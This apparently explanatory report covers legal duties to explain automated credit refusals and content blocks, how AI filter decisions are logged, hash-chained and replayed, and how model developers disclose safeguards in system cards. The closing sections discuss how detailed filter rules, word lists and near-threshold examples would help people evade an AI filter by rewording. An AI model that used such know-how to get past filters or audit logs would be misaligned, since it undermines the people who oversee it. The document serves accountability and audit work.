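MTR Legal's *Bank fined for GDPR breach* describes a Berlin bank that rejected a credit card application from a man with a high income and a good credit rating, then gave him only general information about its scoring procedure when he asked why. The city's data protection commissioner fined the bank 300,000 euros, according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

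The last version is a counterfactual: "You have lived at your current address for five months. If you had lived there for two years, and nothing else had been different, you would have scored 611 and we would have approved the loan." This identifies the data and how they affected the result, so a European court could well accept it. It also shows that the lender's chat assistant was wrong to suggest reapplying in six months.

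The counterfactual would satisfy Regulation B only if length of residence was a principal reason and the letter also gave any other principal reasons. A counterfactual identifies a change that would have been enough for approval, but the factor changed is not always the one that counted most. If the lender had written instead that it would have approved a loan of 11,000 euros rather than 12,000, that could be true and useful, even though the amount might have lowered her score far less than her address or her debts did.

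Conversely, a letter that gave the reason as "length of residence" could be adequate in the United States if that was the only principal reason, but it would probably not be detailed enough in Europe, because the customer would not learn how the lender had used that fact. A lender operating in both places would do best to send both the counterfactual and a list of the principal reasons.

### Reasons for removing content

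All these rights concern decisions such as refusing credit. The closest legal model for explaining a filter's decision is in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Article 17 requires services that host users' content to give a "statement of reasons" when they remove or restrict any of it for being illegal or breaking their rules.

Suppose the customer posts "This refusal is killing me" on a social network, and a filter removes it. The network has to tell her what it did and which facts it relied on. It must also say whether automated tools were used to detect the post or make the decision, which law or rule she broke and why, and how she can appeal. This explanation has to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible in the circumstances.

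The network could write that an automated system removed her post under its rule against content about self-harm because the post refers to killing. She could then appeal on the ground that she was using a figure of speech. The network's statement would justify the removal by giving a reason the post breaks the rule, but it wouldn't explain why the filter gave the post a high score. Someone could write the statement after reading the post and the rule, without knowing anything about the classifier.

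Online platforms, except the smallest, must also send their statements to a public database run by the European Commission. *The DSA's Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) analysed all 353 million statements that the eight largest social media platforms submitted in the database's first 100 days, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports. The platforms followed the database's structure only in part, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, most of all for X, formerly Twitter. These problems arose partly because the structure didn't always suit what the platforms had to report. The database doesn't contain the posts, so outsiders can find contradictions in it but can't tell whether a platform's reason for removing a post fits that post.

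The lender's customer probably couldn't use Article 17 against the filter that blocked her chat message, because the lender's assistant answers messages and doesn't host or publish them for her. The other laws are unlikely to help either. Regulation B and the Consumer Credit Directive cover credit decisions, Article 86 covers listed high-risk systems, and the GDPR's rules on automated decisions require a significant effect. She might argue that the filter had such an effect by stopping her from contesting a refusal, but her second message got through. She may therefore have no way under these laws to ask why the filter blocked "killing", though she has several ways to ask about the score.

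### Whether the reasons have to be true

Regulation B comes closest to requiring a faithful explanation. Its commentary requires the "actual reasons" for a denial, even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. Under the GDPR, a company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", so a convincing account of a different procedure isn't enough. The Digital Services Act requires a platform to state the facts it relied on. Article 86 of the AI Act has no such wording, though a court would presumably not accept invented reasons as "meaningful".

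Checking an explanation is much harder. The Vienna court worried that if people couldn't verify an explanation, any company could give a false one. Its expert suggested that Dun & Bradstreet provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could compare hers with them. The Court of Justice did not adopt this suggestion or give her a general right to verify the explanation. It confirmed that she could check whether her personal data were correct, and it required the firm to explain why the score it gave her differed from the one that led to the refusal.

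CK had grounds for suspicion only because the firm's answer contradicted what had happened to her. If the firm had made up a reason that fitted the refusal, such as a recent change of address, she would probably have believed it.

A regulator can do more, since the GDPR gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need. An inspector with access to the lender's model could test the counterfactual letter in a few minutes by changing five months to two years, leaving everything else the same, and checking whether the score rises to 611. Testing whether length of residence was a principal reason would take longer, because the inspector would need to know whom the lender had compared the customer with and whether the lender's technique for estimating each factor's share was reliable.

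*Slave to the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2017) warned that the explanations computer scientists have developed may not supply what the law means by "meaningful information". Regulators also have to check whether companies comply. Hamburg's data protection authority fined a finance company 492,000 euros in September 2025. According to the GDPR Enforcement Tracker, the company's automated system had wrongly turned down applicants with good credit scores, and the company had not responded adequately when they asked why. In the United States, the consumer bureau has said it will limit its enforcement to what statutes require, which leaves more of the checking to the states and other federal agencies.

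## Recording what went in, what came out and what was blocked

An inspector who wants to check a lender's reasons for refusing a loan or blocking a message needs to look at the log to see what the system did. Software writes each entry when the event happens, so no employee chooses afterwards what to keep. But a log can still contain too little information to reconstruct an event.

### What a log has to hold

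The customer's second message to the lender's chat assistant, "Please tell me why you refused my loan," went through every stage of the system. To reconstruct what happened to it, an outsider would need roughly these entries:

| What to record | Entry for this message |
|---|---|
| Time and conversation | 14:04, conversation 8812 |
| Input | her exact words, and the lender's standing instructions to the assistant |
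| Input filter | name and version, score 0.07, threshold 0.80, result "passed" |
| Retrieved documents | her application form, as it stood at 14:04 |
| Tool calls | a lookup of her application's status, which returned "refused" |
| Model | name and exact version |
| Settings | temperature, random seed, software version, type of chip |
| Draft output | the model's reply, with the sentence about reapplying |
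| Output filter | version of the rule list, the rule that matched, the sentence it replaced |
| Final output | the reply the customer received |
| Human overrides | none |

Retrieved documents are files that the system fetches and adds to the model's input. A tool call is a request from the model to another program, such as a database. A human override is an employee's decision to reverse a control's action, for example by releasing a blocked message.

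Without the draft, it would look in the log as if the assistant had written a sentence that really came from a rule. The draft is easy to leave out because nobody outside the lender sees it. The log also needs the filter's version, because a supplier can update a filter and keep the product's name. If the supplier replaced the filter in April, an inspector who tested the new one in May would learn nothing certain about a message the old one blocked in March.

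### Detecting changes to a log

A log is weak evidence if the company that keeps it can secretly rewrite it. Suppose the customer complains about her blocked message, and an employee changes its score from 0.91 to 0.99 so that the block looks better justified. In an ordinary database, the change might leave no trace.

A hash chain makes such changes detectable. It relies on a hash function, a program that turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, finding another text that has the same fingerprint should be infeasible. The lender's software would build the chain like this:

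1. It writes entry 1 and computes its fingerprint, F1.
2. It writes entry 2, joins F1 to it, and computes the fingerprint of the two together, F2.
3. It continues in the same way, so that each fingerprint depends on the new entry and on the fingerprint before it: Fn = hash(Fn−1 + entry n).
4. Every midnight, it sends the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor.

To check the log, the auditor recomputes the whole chain from entry 1 and compares the results with the fingerprints received each night. If someone has altered entry 1, then F1, F2 and every later fingerprint will be different. Deleting an entry or swapping two has the same effect.

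The nightly message to the auditor is essential because an employee who could edit the log could also recompute every later fingerprint, making the altered chain consistent. The edit could be detected only by comparing the chain with the auditor's copy, which the employee can't reach.

Even then, the chain protects entries only after the auditor receives a fingerprint that covers them. An employee could still change the 14:02 entry at 15:00. The chain also can't show that entries were accurate when written, or that the software recorded every message. An auditor who suspected missing entries would need an independent count, such as the number of requests on the filter supplier's invoice.

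### Why replaying a message can give a different reply

Even with a complete and trustworthy log, an auditor who runs the customer's message again often won't get the same reply.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same input should produce the same text every time.

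*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, describes a test of this. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the statement that Feynman was born on May 11, 1918. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

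The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up a huge number of values for each token, and a tiny difference is enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal probabilities. If the model then picks a different token, it generates every later token from different text.

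The order of the additions changes from one run to the next mostly because the server's workload changes. The server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The reply to the lender's customer could therefore depend on how many other people were writing at 14:04, even though nothing in their messages reached hers. When Thinking Machines Lab repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, it got exactly the same answer each time. It concluded that the common explanation, that the chip's parallel cores finish in an unpredictable order, is mostly wrong.

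The lab then fixed the order of additions regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out the same. This slowed the system. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports reducing the average slowdown to about 34% in SGLang, a program for serving language models. Each request to SGLang can also include a seed, a number that fixes the random choices, so that replies at higher temperatures are repeatable too.

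A different chip or software version can still change the result, so the log should record both. A lender that rents its model also depends on the supplier to offer repeatable replies and to keep the old version running. Unless all these conditions are met, a mismatch between the replay and the logged reply doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the log.

A learned filter does the same kind of arithmetic, so its scores may also shift slightly. With a threshold of 0.80, a message that scored 0.91 would still be blocked, but one that scored almost exactly 0.80 could be blocked on Monday and pass on Tuesday. Explaining the block would then require the score recorded at the time.

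### What the AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must provide "a level of traceability" that suits the system's purpose, but the Act does not define "traceability". The logs must cover events that help identify risks and substantial modifications, and events that help providers and deployers monitor the system.

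The article sets minimum log contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which includes software that picks out faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs led to a match, and who verified the result. The article lists no minimum contents for the lender's scoring model, so its provider could record every input, score and version number, or much less, and argue in either case that the level of traceability was appropriate.

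Article 12 also applies only to high-risk systems. Credit scoring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, but a chat assistant that answers customers' questions probably isn't. The Act may therefore require a log for the score of 571 but not for the blocked message.

Article 19 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and *Article 26* (European Commission edition) requires the same of deployers. They may have to keep them longer if the system's purpose requires it, and other laws, "in particular" those on data protection, can override this period. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU governance rules instead keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires them to keep.

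Both duties cover only logs the company controls. If a supplier runs a system on its own computers and returns only verdicts, the deployer may control little more than a list of them.

These duties have not started. The July 2026 amendment moved the start date for credit assessment and other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives 2 August 2028 as the start date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows no change to the wording of Article 12.

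### Two draft standards

A provider deciding what to log will probably look to a harmonised standard. Once the EU's Official Journal cites this kind of European technical standard, anyone who follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are preparing one on logging, prEN 18229-1.

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI trustworthiness framework* (May 2026) is organised around the purposes in Article 12. It has separate clauses on events that point to hazards, events that may indicate a substantial modification, and events that providers and deployers need for monitoring. Other clauses cover storage, retention, protecting the log, and privacy. The draft also covers continual reassessment of which events to log, so a provider can't settle the list once at launch.

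According to its introduction, the draft sets requirements for "how to determine exactly which events are logged". It refers to a companion standard on risk management, so which events are logged may depend largely on what each provider considers a risk. A provider worried about wrongly refused applicants might log events that a provider worried about fraud would not.

The draft also relies on an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, which describes common capabilities and requirements for logging events in AI systems and provides a model of the information to record. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one connects it to the AI Act. This arrangement follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European bodies to avoid duplicating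 work.

Neither standard was final when Smith wrote in June 2026. The international one had just reached its final-draft stage, and a catalogue still listed it as a final draft in September. The European draft went out for comment on 28 May 2026, and its catalogue entry, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), gives a publication date of 30 May 2027. If that date holds, providers of credit-scoring systems will have about six months to apply the standard before Article 12 takes effect. They would benefit from the presumption at that point only if the Official Journal had also cited the standard.

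### FINRA's suggestion

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, is less demanding. *GenAI*, part of FINRA's 2026 report to those firms, recommends ongoing monitoring of prompts and outputs. This monitoring "may include" storing logs of both and tracking which model version the firm used and when.

The advice appears in a list of things that firms "may want to consider", so it doesn't oblige anyone to keep a log. But FINRA notes that its existing rules, including those on supervision and recordkeeping, apply to generative AI as they do to any other tool, so a firm that kept no records could still break one of them.

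FINRA's advice on logs doesn't mention filter scores or thresholds. A firm could store every prompt and output and still be unable to tell which control had blocked a message. In its report, FINRA is more concerned about agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks by themselves. It warns that their long sequences of steps can make outcomes hard to trace, and suggests that firms consider how to track what agents do.

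### What a log reveals about a filter's mistakes

A reader can learn a lot about a filter from a log that explains none of the filter's decisions. Suppose the lender's assistant receives a million messages, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. The input filter catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others.

| | Blocked | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
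| Harmless | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |
| Total | 5,985 | 994,015 | 1,000,000 |

Only 990 of the 5,985 blocks, about 17%, are correct. The filter wrongly blocks just 0.5% of harmless messages, but there are so many of them that these mistakes outnumber the harmful messages. A supplier can therefore truthfully tell a lender that the filter catches 99% of harmful messages, while the lender's customers are right to complain that five in six blocks are mistakes. If 1% of messages were harmful instead, the same filter would make 9,900 correct blocks and 4,950 wrong ones, so two thirds of its blocks would be correct.

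If the lender logged only blocked messages to save space, its staff could find the 17% by reading the log, but not the ten harmful messages that got through.

They also couldn't tell whether ten harmful messages got through or a thousand. A worse filter might receive a million messages, 2,000 of them harmful, and catch 990 of those, miss 1,010, and wrongly block 4,995 harmless ones. Its log of blocked messages would have the same totals as the good filter's, 990 right and 4,995 wrong, although it catches less than half of the harmful messages.

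If the lender also logged the messages that passed, staff could read a random sample of 10,000. The sample would contain about ten harmful messages on average with the bad filter, but with the good filter it would contain one only about one time in ten. A sample that size is too small to distinguish a filter that misses 10 messages from one that misses 50, so staff might also read messages that scored just below the threshold, where mistakes are more likely. They could find those messages only if the log kept scores for messages that passed, and reading them wouldn't catch a harmful message that the filter scored at 0.05.

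Someone has to decide which messages are harmful, and a different reviewer might reach different totals. Gaps in the log can also limit what an auditor finds. For biometric systems, the AI Act's minimum requires a record of inputs that led to a match. If a log kept no other inputs, an auditor could use it to find people the system wrongly identified, but not those it failed to recognise.

An output filter can also hide what the model itself does. The New York Times and other newspapers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and want to know how often its chatbot, ChatGPT, reproduces their articles. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the court ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs from before it added a filter to block the reproduction of protected books and articles. Later logs of what users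 received would show less copying, even if the model still generated just as much.

### Full logs against privacy

The newspapers' lawsuit has also become a dispute about whether OpenAI should keep such logs. A full log records what people told a chatbot in private. The lender's would contain the customer's application form, her refusal and the sentence about how it was killing her. Under the GDPR, organisations may hold only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation), and only for as long as they need it. In many cases people can also have their data deleted.

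OpenAI had been deleting some conversations, including those that users asked it to delete. At a conference in January 2025, the magistrate judge refused the newspapers' request to preserve everything, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the conversations that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that users had asked for deletion and that many privacy laws provided for it.

Four months later, on 13 May 2025, the judge changed course and ordered OpenAI to keep and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user or a privacy law required their deletion (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). She noted that OpenAI still had not said whether it would preserve the logs without an order, and that the newspapers' evidence suggested a significant number of conversations had been deleted.

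The order lasted less than five months. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended the duty to keep new logs on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already set apart, except conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had listed, wherever the users were.

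The newspapers then asked to see 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search them and hand over only those that involved the newspapers, but Wang rejected the offer. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld her orders and dismissed the objection that they invaded users' privacy. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* calls the demand an invasion of privacy and says the company has complied.

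In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to punish OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of relevant conversations or made them unsearchable, according to CADE's *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case* (2026).

Both sides have a serious argument. Deleted conversations may differ from the ones that remain. If people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were more likely to delete their conversations, the surviving logs would understate how often it happened, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this. Letting OpenAI choose the relevant conversations would also have meant trusting the defendant to select the evidence. On the other hand, the people who deleted their conversations had no part in the lawsuit and could hardly have expected a newspaper's lawyers to have a claim on what they wrote. Any company that keeps full logs for safety exposes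 its users to the same risk, since a court may later require the logs for another purpose.

For a filter, a company can avoid some of this conflict, because an auditor needs only a random sample to estimate how many harmful messages get through. The lender could keep every blocked message for six months, keep a random 1% of the messages that passed, and delete the rest within days. In the example above, that 1% would be about 9,940 messages, enough to expose the bad filter.

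Sampling is unreliable for investigating individual complaints, though, because a customer who complained a month after getting a false answer from the assistant would have a 99% chance of finding the record gone.

Removing an entry from a hash chain also breaks the chain, so the lender can store messages separately and put only their fingerprints in the chain. When it deletes a message, the fingerprint stays and the auditor's check still works. It should combine each message with a random number before computing the fingerprint, and delete that number along with the message. Otherwise, someone could guess a short message and confirm the guess by computing its fingerprint.

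### A score without a reason

Suppose the lender logs every item in the opening table, protects the log with a hash chain, and can replay any message exactly. The log would fully explain the edit to the assistant's reply, because a written rule made that edit. But replaying the blocked message would only produce the same score of 0.91, and an inspector still wouldn't know why the score was so high.

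Searching the log for similar messages might help a little. If 40 customers had used the word "killing" and the filter had blocked 31 of their messages, that would suggest that the word was the cause, but the filter could also be reacting to other signs of anger, since people who write "killing" may be angrier than other customers. The log will rarely contain two messages that differ by a single word, because it holds only what customers happened to send. The lender's staff would have to write the second message themselves, as they did when they replaced "killing" with "upsetting".

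## Disclosing how a system was built

The customer can't learn from the log who trained the filter that blocked her message or what examples they used. She needs disclosure for that, meaning information about the system as a whole that the lender could write once and give to every customer.

### What a company can disclose

The table runs roughly from the least revealing kind of disclosure to the most revealing.

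| Disclosure | What a reader could check with it |
|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | whether the lender uses the system for something its developer advised against |
| Test results | whether the system did well in its developer's tests, and whether outsiders who repeat them get the same results |
| Training-data summary | whether the data covered people like the customer, or included a publisher's articles |
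| Rules for the model's behaviour | whether a strange reply was a fault or what the developer intended |
| Filter policies and error rates | whether a block fits the filter's own policy, and how often such blocks are wrong |
| Source code | which training method the developer used, and how the parts of the system connect |
| Weights, with the code to run them | how the system responds to any input the reader cares to try |

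Even a short policy can be useful. Suppose the lender publishes a policy that its input filter blocks threats of violence and requests for help with fraud. The customer can see that "This refusal is killing me" is neither, so she knows the filter made a mistake, even though she doesn't know why.

Average error rates can mislead. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages, and one harmless message in twenty is in imperfect English. The filter could be blocking 5% of the messages in imperfect English and only about 0.26% of the rest, and the average would still be 0.5%. If a lender published only that average, the figure would be accurate, but an auditor couldn't tell from it whether the filter treats people unequally.

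A model may do well on a test because its training data included the questions and it memorised the answers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 AI companies and found that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Disclosing the weights reveals the most because anyone who has them can experiment freely. An auditor could run a million harmless complaints through the lender's filter overnight. Someone trying to get past the filter could test just as many wordings, and the supplier would never see the attempts.

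### Datasheets, model cards and system cards

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, as electronic components do. It would record why the dataset's creators collected the data, what it contains, how they gathered and cleaned it, and which uses they advise against. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that give a model's intended uses and its test results, broken down by group where that matters. A model card for the lender's scoring model might show how accurately it scores recent immigrants.

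A chat assistant's behaviour depends on its filters as well as its model, so developers of language models now publish system cards, which are supposed to cover both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, published on 1 September, is more than 200 pages long.

Wan and colleagues assessed whether 13 companies disclosed basic information about their models, including size and architecture. Six disclosed none of it, although many of the six had published a model card or technical report.

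### What Anthropic's cards cover

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, with identical weights. Fable is open to anyone and has additional safeguards that block risky work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic states which of the two it used in each test. This matters because a result for Mythos may reveal little about the filtered product that most people use.

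In the card's summary, Anthropic admits that its classifiers will keep blocking some harmless or borderline requests because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch, but they are still more likely to trigger than those of another model, Opus 5. The summary gives no rates for either comparison. A later chapter covers tests of which cyber requests the safeguards block and how well they resist attack.

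The account of the training data is vaguer. Anthropic describes a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. It names its web crawler, ClaudeBot, but doesn't name any datasets or give quantities. A newspaper couldn't use this to find out whether Anthropic had trained on its articles. *Behold Mythos!*, a deeplearning.ai article, lists the earlier Fable 5's training data and methods, size, and architecture as undisclosed.

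But a system card can reveal a control that users would not have noticed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, published on 9 June, originally described safeguards that made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models. Unlike the filters for biology and cybersecurity, these "will not be visible to the user", according to a passage that a reader copied into the thread *System Card* on Hacker News. Two days later, Anthropic revised the card to describe a safeguard that passes such requests to an Opus model, and recorded the change in the card's changelog.

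Descriptions of filters also go out of date. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives. We can't tell from that percentage alone how many of the earlier blocks were mistakes. If the company removed only mistaken blocks, at least 85% of the earlier ones were mistakes. If it also stopped blocking some dangerous requests, the share could have been lower.

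OpenAI also revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it. It expanded its discussion of the limits of its alignment tests, warning that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Anyone who relies on a system card should therefore note the date of the version they read.

### Duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, but most of this documentation is for officials and business customers. The EU's code of practice, a voluntary way to comply, includes a form on which developers describe a model's architecture and size, its training process, the origin of its data, and the computing power and energy used in training. Companies that build products on the model receive part of this information, and the Commission's AI Office and national authorities can request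 the rest. As Wan and colleagues point out, the code only encourages developers to consider publishing any of it.

The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code. The AI Office's template covers the main sources by type, including public datasets, licensed data, scraped websites, user data and synthetic data. For scraped data, developers list the web domains that supplied the most content. A newspaper could learn from this list that a developer had scraped its site heavily, but not which articles the developer had taken.

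According to Wan and colleagues, these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and breaches can be penalised from 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, the deadline to comply is August 2027. By December 2025, seven of the 13 companies in the index had signed the whole code, xAI had signed part of it, and five had not signed.

These rules would cover the language model inside the lender's chat assistant, but not the lender's scoring model, which has only one purpose. For information about the scoring model, the lender will have to rely on the provider's instructions for use under Article 13, from December 2027. A training-data summary also doesn't cover how often the assistant's filters make mistakes.

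### Duties in California

Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of the datasets they trained on. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, whether it includes copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law doesn't specify how detailed a "high-level" summary must be, so two developers could comply while disclosing very different amounts of information.

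The other law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which concerns models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers must publish a report with each new model of this kind. The largest developers must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. In its September card, Anthropic lists this law among those its compliance framework covers. Developers may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why.

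SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which makes it stricter than a simple duty to publish. This prohibition wouldn't help the lender's customer, because a filter that turns away people with ordinary complaints doesn't pose a catastrophic risk, even if it is a nuisance and perhaps an injustice.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index by Wan and colleagues is the third edition of a project that began in 2023. A foundation model is roughly what the AI Act calls a general-purpose model. The team scores each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it has disclosed the size of its training data or how it enforces its usage rules.

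For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports, and the team compiled reports on six others from public material. Two team members scored every indicator independently and discussed any disagreements. The companies could then object or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use their models. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of the safety measures they had trained into their models, and no company published enough for outsiders to reproduce such an evaluation.

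The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Its fall in 2025 is hard to interpret because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, several others became stricter, and the team assessed a different set of companies. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, the average rose from about 36 in 2023 to 43 in 2025, though all six scored lower in 2025 than in 2024. The share of companies that agreed to submit reports also fell from 74% to 30% in a year, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary.

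Some companies clearly disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data in 2024 and withheld it in 2025. In 2024 OpenAI referred to a fairly full description of its controls, in which learned and rule-based classifiers flagged text, staff checked that the classifiers were blocking the right things, and repeat offenders received warnings, suspensions or bans. Wan and colleagues found that the card for its 2025 model, o3, gave much less detail on enforcement.

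The index gives a company a point if its statement is specific enough, and Wan and colleagues describe no step for checking whether the statement is accurate. If the index had an indicator for false-positive rates, a supplier could report 0.5% for a filter whose real rate was 5% and score as well as an honest competitor. The index also counts only public information, so a company that disclosed everything to regulators but published nothing would score close to zero.

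Publication is still useful because it gives outsiders a claim to test. An auditor who measures a rate of 5% can show that the supplier misled its customers only if the supplier has committed to a lower figure.

### Publishing the source code

People who distrust an automated decision sometimes demand the system's source code. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016) argue that publishing the code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding the system's owner to account.

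Disclosing a system's code isn't sufficient, partly because code is hard to read. Most people can't read it, and even experts often struggle to predict what a program will do. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* gives the example of Heartbleed, a security flaw in software that hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on. The code was public, yet the flaw went unnoticed for more than two years.

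Publishing code also doesn't prove that the owner used it. A lender could publish one program and run another. As Kroll and colleagues note, owners regularly change complicated systems, so a published rule may be obsolete before anyone has analysed it.

Disclosure isn't always necessary, because cryptography offers other ways to check a system. Before it accepts any applications, the lender could give a regulator a cryptographic commitment, which is a fingerprint of its scoring model made with the same kind of hash function that protects a log. The regulator learns nothing useful about the model, but the lender can't secretly replace it later, because a different model would have a different fingerprint.

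If the customer then complained, the lender could prove that the model it committed to gives her application a score of 571, while keeping the model secret. It would use a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Kroll and colleagues call the goal "procedural regularity", meaning that the same rule applies to everyone and that its owner fixed it before knowing whom it would affect. This doesn't make the rule a good one, as they acknowledge, and a model that unfairly marked down every recent immigrant could meet this standard.

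The case against relying on source code is stronger for learned models because, as Kroll and colleagues note, the code shows the learning method but not the rule that the model derived from data.

The alternatives Kroll and colleagues propose are harder to apply to large learned models. A fingerprint of a few million weights is easy to compute, but a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than the calculation it concerns, and they concede that their methods can be inefficient for some applications. Proving that one credit score was computed correctly is much more practical than doing the same for every reply from a chat assistant. Kroll and colleagues also want each decision to be reproducible from the rule and its inputs, but a language model's reply can vary with server load unless the operator accepts a slower system.

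Disclosing the scoring model's weights along with its code would let an auditor run it on thousands of invented applicants and see whether a short address history lowers the score of people who are otherwise good risks. The auditor could learn much from these tests, but almost nothing from reading the weights. Kroll and colleagues regard testing a system only from the outside as the weakest way to examine it, because someone who can see how software is designed can test its parts separately, though that advantage is smaller when the parts are millions of unlabelled numbers.

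None of this excuses a lender that chooses a model it can't explain. Kroll and colleagues point out that using such a system instead of one people can interpret is itself a design decision. In *The fallacy of inscrutability*, Kroll (2018) later argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable, contrary to the view that black-box software must make important decisions inscrutable. In government, efforts to make AI transparent have shifted away from disclosing source code and data, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem*.

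### Trade secrets

Companies often withhold information as a trade secret. Under EU law, information qualifies if it is secret, if it has commercial value because it is secret, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *High-risk AI transparency?* (Söderlund, 2025) notes that this protection can last indefinitely. Even a simple decision tree that anyone could follow may therefore be a black box to everyone outside the company. Söderlund accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in stopping competitors from copying their systems, but cites research showing that they also use secrecy to hide unrepresentative data and other faults.

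Anthropic said the information for 27 of the index's 100 indicators was proprietary. Google argued more specifically that figures for computing power, combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, could help competitors and "bad actors" work out its approach.

That is plausible for computing power, but much less so for the rate at which a filter blocks harmless messages, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a filter. Security isn't always a convincing reason either. Wan and colleagues observe that Anthropic and Google, which both cite security when they withhold other information, disclosed enough about how they protect their weights from theft to earn a point for it.

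### When disclosure helps misuse

Disclosing detailed rules can help people evade a system. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax audits. If the authorities published the signs of fraud they look for, tax cheats would avoid showing them. The danger is greatest when the signs are easy to change. Anyone can reword a message to a chatbot in seconds, whereas a loan applicant can't easily double her income to improve her credit score.

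The riskiest things to publish therefore include a filter's word list and examples of messages that scored just below the threshold. A general policy is much safer, and error rates fall in between. An overall error rate gives an attacker little help, but if a supplier revealed that its filter missed 30% of fraudulent requests in Polish, fraudsters would know which language to use.

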